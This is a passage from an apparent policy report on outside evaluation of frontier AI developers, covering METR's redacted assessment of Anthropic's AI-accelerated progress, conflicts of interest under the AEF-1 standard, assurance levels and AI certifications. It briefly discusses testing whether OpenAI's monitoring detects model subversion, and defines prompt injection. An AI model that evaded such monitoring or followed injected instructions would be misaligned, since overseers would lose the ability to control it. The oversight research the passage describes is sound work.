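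METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores on METR's main measure, an index that combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

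METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought other causes had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

The difference between Anthropic's public and private reports, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), may be the most useful result for judging the value of access. In the public report, from August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The central estimate in the private report was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below this than above it, but considered a factor above two plausible. From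 figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's public statement that the figure was less than two was accurate, since the figure was 1.97. But a reader could easily have assumed a much lower number, such as 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No outsider could have made that correction without seeing the private report, and Anthropic let METR publish the correction.

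Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was trying to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," which is a sensible concern, especially in a report about what speeds up AI development. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently.

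News coverage then left out some of METR's caveats. AP (2026) reported in its opening summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting this to well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR also recently tested OpenAI's monitoring of its models, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

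### Access without authority

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that outsiders' access to AI companies produces useful results. Access alone does not guarantee this, because an evaluator can spend months in an office reading documents that the company selected, or run hundreds of tests that nobody can repeat. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Other people can question the methods METR's November report used to analyse test scores, but they cannot check its interviews or redacted evidence.

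Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, because METR is too small and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR also has close ties to the people it examines. It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under accountants' independence rules.

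The comparison with bank supervision supports Gyges's point about authority. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss, and the regulator can order changes. METR can publish a report but cannot require anyone to act on it. Amodei's promise that evaluators will verify safety commitments could therefore reassure the public more than the arrangement justifies.

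The case against METR's honesty is weaker. In November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and suggested that one of Anthropic's public statements could have been more informative. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have written either. METR's friendly ties to Anthropic also make this criticism easier to believe, though they make its agreement that risk was low harder to take at face value. An evaluator without those ties might have reached the same conclusion with the same access, but nobody has tested this.

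Familiarity could become a bigger problem over time. Six people who eat lunch with Anthropic's staff every day will learn how the company works, but may also come to accept its explanations more readily. METR could guard against this by having colleagues who don't work in Anthropic's office review the draft conclusions. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address people moving between jobs but not friendships that form on site.

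Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak. An OpenAI employee who is not on Apollo's approved list and wants to raise a concern with Apollo has to accept that OpenAI will hear about it. The safest choice may be to say nothing, and then Apollo will never learn of the concern. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

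The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work and governance but do not replace them. Internal teams know their systems better and are there every day to fix what they find. This argument is reasonable, but an industry body has an obvious interest in keeping the main responsibility with its members. The signatories of the open letter add that embedded evaluators should not replace wider access for other researchers or greater openness to the public. If a company answered every critic by pointing to its embedded evaluators, the public could end up knowing less than before.

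### Is this an audit?

The arrangements meet some of the five conditions for an assurance engagement quite well. METR, Apollo and Transluce are separate from the companies they examine, and they write for outside readers. Goodfire's work is an exception, because its main readers are the people whose work it examines. The subjects of the evaluations are also clear enough. Descriptions such as "Anthropic's models as of 15 July" and "OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run" show what the evaluators examined and, by implication, what they did not.

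The lack of settled criteria is the biggest difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. For example, Anthropic claims that a risk is "low", but two careful reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether that word applies. The early warning threshold is closer to a usable criterion, but METR could say only that the models had plausibly crossed it.

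METR had better evidence than any outsider without inside access, but not enough for assurance. Its researchers, like Anthropic's, were significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of what they saw. An accountant unable to resolve such doubts would have had to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. METR gave estimates with wide ranges and explained its doubts. This was more useful to readers than silence, but an insurer should not treat the estimates as a clean audit opinion.

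A redacted report can still meet the condition for a written report, since financial auditors don't publish their evidence either. But their readers can rely on established accounting rules, legal requirements for independence and inspectors who can examine the auditor's files. METR's readers have none of these protections, so hidden evidence is a bigger problem for them. Giving a second evaluator access to the unredacted material would help, even if the public never saw it.

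METR's work at Anthropic is therefore an independent, high-access evaluation, and its reviews of the risk reports also check claims, as an audit does. Apollo's pilot could come closer to an audit because it starts from four stated claims. Apollo and OpenAI would first have to decide what counts as a "strong" test and how often monitoring must catch subversion for it to be called detectable.

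## AEF-1: the evaluators' own standard and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025, several months before Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their offices. The document, about 19 pages long, sets minimum terms for evaluators' work and includes a checklist that they fill in for each evaluation.

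According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, is the first author of AEF-1. Kalkar and colleagues list Charles Foster, who works on policy at METR, and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the co-authors. The Forum noted in September that all three organisations were early adopters of the standard. These authors work for organisations that the standard applies to, so they knew first-hand how a company can obstruct a test, but they had little reason to write rules that their own colleagues or donors would fail. Most of the published criticism concerns the rules that apply to those colleagues and donors.

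### What the standard requires

METR's *November 2025 progress report* describes AEF-1 as a standard for independence, access and transparency in evaluations. It applies to one evaluation at a time, so an organisation can meet it in one evaluation and fail it in another.

According to Adan and colleagues' summary of the conditions on access and resources, an evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and should ideally be able to study its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results. If a chatbot developer gave a research group two days and a fixed list of permitted questions, the evaluation would fall short of AEF-1 even if nobody in the group had any tie to the developer.

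Adan and colleagues compared several African projects with AEF-1, but cautioned that it fits some of them imperfectly. In one international exercise, staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute annotated Kiswahili answers that Singapore's institute had produced on its own platform. Adan and colleagues concluded that Kenya had neither independent access nor freedom of analysis.

The research community Masakhane had more control over the Uhura project. Its members translated two sets of test questions into six African languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI supplied free credits, and the companies could end access at any time. Several co-authors also worked for OpenAI. AEF-1 did not exist yet, but its checklist would have revealed this connection because it includes a question about whether anyone on the team works for the developer or a direct competitor.

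Adan and colleagues also point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing. If a developer turns a research group away, there is no evaluation and so no checklist. A developer could therefore admit only friendly evaluators and still have a good checklist for every evaluation.

### Ties that AEF-1 forbids and ties it leaves to disclosure

AEF-1's clearest prohibition is on control by the developer. To meet the standard, an evaluator must be able to state that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over it. For most other ties, the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the checklist includes specific questions about some of them.

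*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* examines the gaps between those questions. It is the more detailed of two critical posts that the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published in late 2026, and the last four rows of the table follow its analysis.

| Tie | Treatment under AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the evaluator's organisation or finances | The evaluation does not meet the standard |
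| A competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose the stake |
| Someone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor | The evaluator must answer a specific question about it |
| Someone on the team recently left the developer, used to advise it, or is discussing a job there | No specific question |
| An evaluator's sister owns shares in the developer | No specific question |
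| The evaluator hopes for more access later | No specific question |
| A donor to the evaluator owns shares in the developer | No specific question |

Bak-Coleman calls these gaps loopholes. The word fits the checklist better than the standard as a whole, because the general duty to disclose potential conflicts still applies to ties not covered by any question. A pending job offer is a potential conflict on any ordinary reading, so an evaluator who concealed one would breach AEF-1 even after answering every question truthfully. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it.

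Other complaints in the post are weaker. Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1's 19 pages with the roughly one-page conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, but AEF-1 also covers access, resources and transparency. The complaint that AEF-1 ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest is more serious. Bak-Coleman counted 39 references, almost all about AI and about a third of them to the authors' own work. Someone who knew the medical literature would probably have thought to ask about recent jobs.

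### A correct answer that leaves something out

METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress is a useful test of how much a reader can learn from such disclosures.

The published facts about control are mostly reassuring. METR charged Anthropic no fee, though it did get free use of AI models. METR also states on its home page that AI companies have given it access and free usage, which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering", so the benefit extends beyond any single assessment. This would amount to the operational dependence that Anthropic wants evaluators to avoid if METR could not afford to buy the same usage itself.

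METR did not fully control how the results were presented, because Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, but someone who knew only that the evaluators had "analytic autonomy" would not expect redactions.

The criticism concerned the entry on employment, where METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was correct, since discussing a job is different from holding one, but a reader who saw only the "No" would not learn that an evaluator might soon join Anthropic.

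Discussing a job with the company under evaluation can affect an evaluator's judgement more than having worked there in the past, because the company can still decide whether to make an offer and how much to pay. How much this matters depends on the person's role in the evaluation. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, so one full-time member would have done about 40% of the work, while someone who checked a single chart would have had almost no influence. METR's two November reports criticised Anthropic, but one person could still have left out a harsher criticism.

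### Four documented cases

Bak-Coleman gives four real examples of the gaps and links each to public sources. The table separates what those sources establish, according to Bak-Coleman, from what they leave open.

| Case | What the sources establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Job talks | Someone on METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it | Whether the talks affected any conclusion |
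| Luke Hewitt | Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that tested GPT-4o | Whether the earlier work affected his view of the model |
| Tom Cunningham | Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, and METR credits him in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent employment | Whether the old job made him kinder or harsher towards OpenAI |
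| Goodfire | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026 | Whether Anthropic still owns shares or has any control |

Bak-Coleman describes the evaluations as "clearly captured", a stronger claim than these cases support. The cases show that ties existed and that AEF-1's specific questions missed most of them, but none shows that a tie changed a finding.

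Hewitt's case looks most like what accountants call self-review, because he had contributed to the developer's own account of a model he later tested. The two pieces of work covered different subjects, persuasion and mental health, but both concern how a chatbot influences people. Readers of the Transluce report would want to know about the earlier role, even if they then decided it hardly matters.

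Cunningham's case is the best evidence that the wording of the checklist affects what evaluators disclose. If METR had read the general duty as covering recent jobs, it would presumably have disclosed his. But METR may have considered the job and decided it was not a conflict. Either way, people who relied on the checklist did not learn about the job.

Goodfire's case is different because any bias would probably run against OpenAI. An evaluator partly owned by Anthropic might gain from an embarrassing report on Anthropic's rival, so its praise would be more convincing than its criticism. It would be just as troubling if OpenAI controlled an evaluator of Anthropic, yet AEF-1's ban on control would not cover that arrangement, because it names only the developer under examination. OpenAI presumably knew about Anthropic's investment, which Goodfire had announced publicly, and chose Goodfire anyway.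 Goodfire also writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. These facts reduce the danger in this case, but the gap in AEF-1 remains. The Forum has since set a stricter minimum in its September letter, which rules out embedded evaluators that any leading AI company owns or governs.

### Family, future access and donors

Bak-Coleman also describes a hypothetical evaluator whose independence is compromised in several ways. He co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from the charity of the company's investor. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that a critical report would end his access. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

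The sister's shares would be the easiest problem to fix. A question about close relatives would need a definition of "close", and the evaluator might not know what a brother or cousin owns. A rule could therefore limit the duty to what the evaluator knows or could reasonably find out.

Hope of future access is much harder to record on a form, because almost every evaluator has it. Adan and colleagues raise a similar concern. They treat the ability to continue testing as part of independence, and draw on Meredith Whittaker's research on how academics who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose access. A checklist for a finished evaluation could at least include whether the evaluator was negotiating the next one at the time, as Transluce may be when it writes its first report on OpenAI.

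The complaint about donors builds on an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which mapped the people and money connecting AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for instance, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and ran a programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies had the same relationship with a group that certified them as clean.

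The map was made with extensive help from AI, and Bak-Coleman asks readers to report errors, so each connection needs checking before anyone relies on it. The number of connections also doesn't measure influence, because most people in any small profession have worked with each other, and a grant that a charity made five years ago gets the same kind of line as a current one.

Shared donors can cause a problem even if no donor interferes. If three evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a danger, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it about once in a thousand cases. If they share donors who care about the same few risks, and hire people who think alike, the chance that all three miss it could be close to one in ten. Agreement among the three may then be little better evidence than one evaluator's opinion.

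Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs. Moving shares to a charity removes the investor's personal profit. But if the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when AI companies do well, and an evaluator that depends on its grants gains a remote interest in those companies' success. That interest is probably too small to sway anyone's judgement of a particular test, but readers can only judge that for themselves if they know about it, and AEF-1 has no question that would prompt an evaluator to disclose it.

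### How far back a disclosure should go

Scientific journals usually ask about recent competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, a general science journal, treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman presents this as normal practice and cites the medical journal *JAMA* as another example of a look-back rule. AEF-1's employment question has no look-back period, so a researcher could leave a developer on Friday, start evaluating it on Monday and truthfully answer "No".

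Different periods would have caught different cases. Cunningham described his move in a September 2025 post, eight months before METR's report, so even a one-year rule would probably have covered it. A one-year rule might well have missed Hewitt's advisory work on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but a 48-month rule would have included it. Neither rule would have caught the job talks, which concerned future employment, so disclosing them would take a separate question about current negotiations.

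Longer periods produce longer lists, and readers can miss the one tie that matters in a long list unless it gives each person's role in both jobs. For METR's report of May 2026, a 48-month rule would have reached back to May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. The team would have had to list nearly every job its members had held at an AI company during the current boom.

There is still a good argument for making the period at least as long in AI as in medicine. Other researchers can often repeat a published drug study, and several groups may be studying the same drug. But a report that relies on a company's private records may be the only one of its kind, so its readers depend more on the people who wrote it.

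An evaluator could also limit what people with conflicts do, which is stricter than disclosure but short of a ban. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology do this when they write treatment guidelines together. A panel member with a relevant tie, including one to the maker of a competing product, can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. Under the same rule, someone at an AI evaluator who was discussing a job with the developer could explain how the developer's systems work, while colleagues without ties decided what the evidence meant. That person would still have some influence, since explaining the evidence helps shape the decision.

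### What the evaluators can reply

Few people know how to examine an advanced AI model, and many of them learned by working for a company that builds one. A rule that excluded anyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years might leave independent evaluators who could not tell a good safeguard from a bad one. METR would also have had trouble replacing one member of a team equivalent to two and a half people.

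The shortage of experts is a strong argument against banning people with industry ties, but the journal rules that Bak-Coleman cites concern disclosure. Listing Cunningham's old job would not have stopped him from working on the report. The shortage is a reason for better disclosure, because the field will have to keep using people with such ties.

Some evaluators have policies that go further than AEF-1. METR's policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, is to record the full details of any potential conflict of interest among the staff on a risk assessment, along with what those staff contributed. METR then considers whether publishing all this would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". The test isn't limited to listed relatives or a set period, so it could cover a sister's shares or a job offer. It closely resembles the accountants' test of what an informed third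 party would conclude. Transluce also publishes a policy on its independence.

METR's test is weak because METR's own staff have to judge what an outsider would think. People who work among former employees of AI companies may stop noticing that background. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the Forum's members as a group and suggests that a reasonable person would trust them less. A private policy also cannot replace a good shared minimum standard. The main reason to have a standard is that someone comparing reports from two evaluators, such as an insurer, needs both to have answered the same questions.

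Defenders can also argue that critics know about these ties only because the field is open about them. METR did disclose the job talks, but Bak-Coleman drew the other three cases from personal websites, a list of contributors to a developer's safety report, and company announcements. An energetic critic can find these sources, but a hospital buying a chatbot will not look for them. Disclosure can also make a biased adviser's advice worse, as it did in the experiments with jars of coins, so even a complete list of ties would not settle how far to trust a report.

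An evaluator that discloses more gives its critics more material. If readers treat every disclosed tie as a scandal, evaluators will learn to disclose only what the checklist requires. Specific questions reduce this problem because every evaluator has to answer them and a blank is easy to notice.

Bak-Coleman says that people involved in the Forum got in touch after the post about funding and pointed to AEF-1, which led to the second post. The two sides may be closer than the tone of the posts suggests. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which Bak-Coleman counts as a member but exempts from the criticism about funding, has warned that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". In its September letter, which cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms, the Forum also acknowledges that much more work is needed.

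The Forum published AEF-1 as version 1, and a few more questions would close several of the gaps. Evaluators could state who on the team has worked for or advised an AI company in the past four years, who is discussing a job with one, and which major donors are known to own shares in one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends settling conflicts of interest before a review begins, and the developer could agree by contract at that point not to try to recruit anyone on the team until some months after publication. The conflict created by wanting future access cannot be removed in the same way, because an evaluator that agreed never to return could not check whether the developer had fixed the problems it found.

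## Assurance levels, professional standards and certificates

Two evaluations can both meet AEF-1 but deserve very different levels of confidence. One team may have spent three weeks sending questions to a single model, while another spent a year reading logs, interviewing staff and testing everything the company runs. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this confidence, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Accountants and standards bodies have also written standards, and companies have begun to advertise certificates of compliance with them.

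### Four levels of assurance

At each higher level, the auditor sees more, stays longer, examines more of the company and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | Scope | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | One system | Most of what the company states |
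| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Also some access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | One or more systems, and company practices | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Also full access to all models, training data and internal messages about safety | The whole company | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
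| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, the computing hardware, and inspections at short notice | The whole company, including anything it might be hiding | Very little, such as that well-studied encryption has no unknown flaw |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can reveal honest mistakes and sloppy work but are unlikely to reveal fraud. After an AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most attempts at concealment, though Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party still would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. They intend AAL-4 for cases such as an AI safety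 agreement between the United States and China, where each side might suspect the other of cheating.

An assurance level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI in general. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and expected it to become practical in early to mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and better ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but the group thought that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or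 more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

Some of the embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI go beyond AAL-1. METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on private records and interviews, but it measured the speed of AI progress rather than checking safeguards. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI looks more like AAL-2, since it combines several months of work with access to selected internal records.

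The name "limited assurance" could confuse readers who know the term from accounting. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner giving limited assurance still needs enough evidence to support a conclusion. An AAL-1 auditor, by contrast, takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

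### One claim at each level

Suppose the chatbot developer claims that its filter for biological weapons requests is active on every deployment. The developer has 40 deployments, including its public app, versions customised for large customers, copies on a partner's computers and tools for its own staff.

At AAL-1, the auditor sends dangerous requests to the version the developer provides, once with the filter on and once with it off. This shows whether the filter works on that version. For other versions, the auditor relies on a signed statement from the developer.

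At AAL-2, the auditor asks for the list of deployments, picks some to examine, and compares their settings with the release records. Engineers explain who can switch the filter off and whether anyone has done so. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the models' answers to check that the model under test is the one customers use.

Sampling has limits, though. If the filter is off on two of the 40 deployments and the auditor checks ten at random, the auditor has a 56% chance of missing both. The auditor would have to check 31 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling also can't find a deployment that the developer left off the list.

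At AAL-3, automated monitoring covers all deployments and alerts the auditor when a setting changes. The auditor also compares the computing power the developer uses with the amount its listed deployments and training runs need. A large unexplained difference would suggest that the list is incomplete.

At AAL-4, the auditor no longer assumes that the monitoring data is genuine. The chips produce cryptographic evidence of what software they are running, and auditors take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several teams work separately, inspectors arrive unannounced, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computers.

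Even if the filter is active everywhere, the developer's overall risk may be high. A user might split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces and send them in separate chats. Someone who stole the model could run it without any filter. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from a sound finding about one part of it.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006

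No certificate yet corresponds to an AAL. The best-known AI certificate shows that an organisation's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. To earn it, the organisation has to set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, check whether its measures work, and correct what doesn't. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and suppliers, and the organisation has to justify leaving any out.

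ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, including some on assessors' competence, to the general rules for firms that certify management systems. Neither standard sets a pass mark for a chatbot's answers.

Accounting firms have entered this market too. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reported in July that the US firm Aprio had gained accreditation to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

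### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on the controls of a technology supplier, such as a cloud provider. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that the reports give the supplier's customers independent assurance that controls over their data are well designed and working.

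The AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* says the changes should modernise the criteria to cover technologies such as AI.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answering questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (Zeltser) describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. These controls cover dangers outside SOC 2, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them. The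 Cloud Security Alliance, which contributes to the standard, says certification involves attacks on the agent every quarter and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a certificate for AI agents built for accounting firms' audit and advisory work.

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they called it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026), which makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent itself. The certification is still a pilot, and the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy,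 expects a full launch in early 2027.

It is harder to call the AIUC-1 half "independent". Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. The security commentator Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives AIUC a reason to test carefully, but only where it has insured the agent and the policy covers the harm. AIUC also earns money from certification immediately, while insurance losses may take years to arrive.

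Companies that seek AIUC-1 certificates can also help write the standard. KPMG, the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an agent certified, announced at the same time that it would join the consortium that shapes AIUC-1. The consortium has more than 250 members, so KPMG is unlikely to have much influence alone. But many members may share an interest in controls they can meet cheaply.

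### Why a certified company can have an unsafe model

Suppose the chatbot developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a clean SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. The assessor for the ISO certificate found that the company sets a target for refusing dangerous requests, measures the result every month and investigates when it misses the target. But the company's target was 90% and the chatbot refused 91%, so the management system worked as the company intended even though the chatbot helped with 9% of dangerous requests.

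For the SOC 2 report, an accountant confirmed that only authorised engineers can change the filter and that the system records every change. Those controls help prevent an employee from quietly switching the filter off, but they don't show whether it recognises a dangerous request in Kiswahili.

The AIUC-1 certificate is closer to the chatbot's behaviour, but it may cover a different product. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which to certify. The developer might have chosen a customer-service agent that has little to do with its main chatbot. KPMG's certificate, for example, covers aIQ Capture, a voice agent that interviews the firm's staff to collect their expertise. CFO Dive quotes KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli as saying that certification is evidence of rigour but "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

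Certificates also last longer than model versions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally runs for three years, with yearly checks. A developer that updates an agent every week would release about 13 versions between AIUC's quarterly tests. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the AIUC certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser also advises them to find out which model version, tools and data the audit covered, and warns that a company can meet some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

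All three documents are still useful to a buyer. If nobody at a company is responsible for the filter or records changes to it, it could stay off for months before anyone noticed. An AAL-2 auditor would also need those records. But buyers who want to know how often the chatbot gives a dangerous answer need a test of the chatbot.

### Standards for measurement

Testers also need standards, because a badly designed test can produce a precise but meaningless number. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlined a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A "zero draft" is a preliminary text that NIST prepares and hands to the usual standards committees.

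NIST proposes to treat evaluation as the general term, and testing, verification and validation as narrower ones. Testing measures a characteristic by a strict, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A firm that sends a chatbot 600 fixed requests and counts refusals by a written rule is testing it. Comparing the refusal rate with the developer's specification of 99% is verification. A hospital that wants to know whether the chatbot is suitable for its patients needs validation, because the chatbot could get a perfect score on the test, meet its specification and still be unsuitable.

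The proposed standard would help organisations decide what they want to know and choose a suitable approach. It would not prescribe particular methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly. According to the outline, many test results will be probabilities rather than certainties, and nobody can evaluate some characteristics rigorously enough for high assurance. This is a problem for AAL-3 and AAL-4, because even an auditor with unlimited access can't measure something that nobody has defined.

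NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025, before writing the first public draft. A US industry-led committee then has to propose the draft to the international subcommittee responsible for AI standards, which can accept or reject it. After that, NIST will have no more say over the text than any other contributor. The outline is an early step towards a standard, and no company can earn a certificate for meeting it.

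In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more practical advice. The group used to call itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Best Practice* is a guide for third-party evaluators on automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

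The guide tells evaluators to begin by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then check whether existing sets of questions measure it. If most leading models already score near the maximum, the questions can't distinguish between them. If the questions were in a model's training data, its score may be too high. Evaluators should also compare the software's grades with human judgements on a sample of answers.

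Another step is "elicitation", finding the instructions and settings that bring out a model's real ability. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of biology questions correctly with a plain prompt and 65% with a better one. An evaluator who tried only the plain prompt would underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do. According to the guide, evaluators should record what they changed at each attempt and how it affected the result, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

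The guide leaves out much of what an audit would need. It mostly covers tests of what a model can do, rather than how it tends to behave, and it excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. It specifically excludes tests of whether a model refuses requests, so a firm would need other guidance to check the developer's 99% claim.

| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
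|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | In use, with certificates available |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The firms that issue those certificates | Published in 2025 |
| SOC 2 | A supplier's controls over its systems and customers' data | In use, with new criteria open for comment until 15 January 2027 |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | In use since 2025 |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Both of the above | Pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027 |
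| NIST's zero draft | A framework for designing evaluations | Proposal, with no certificate |
| The international network's guide | How to run automated tests | Published in July 2026 as voluntary advice |

### Accountants who test, or testers who follow professional rules

AI auditors could be accountants who learn to examine AI systems, or AI evaluators who adopt the kind of rules accountants already follow.

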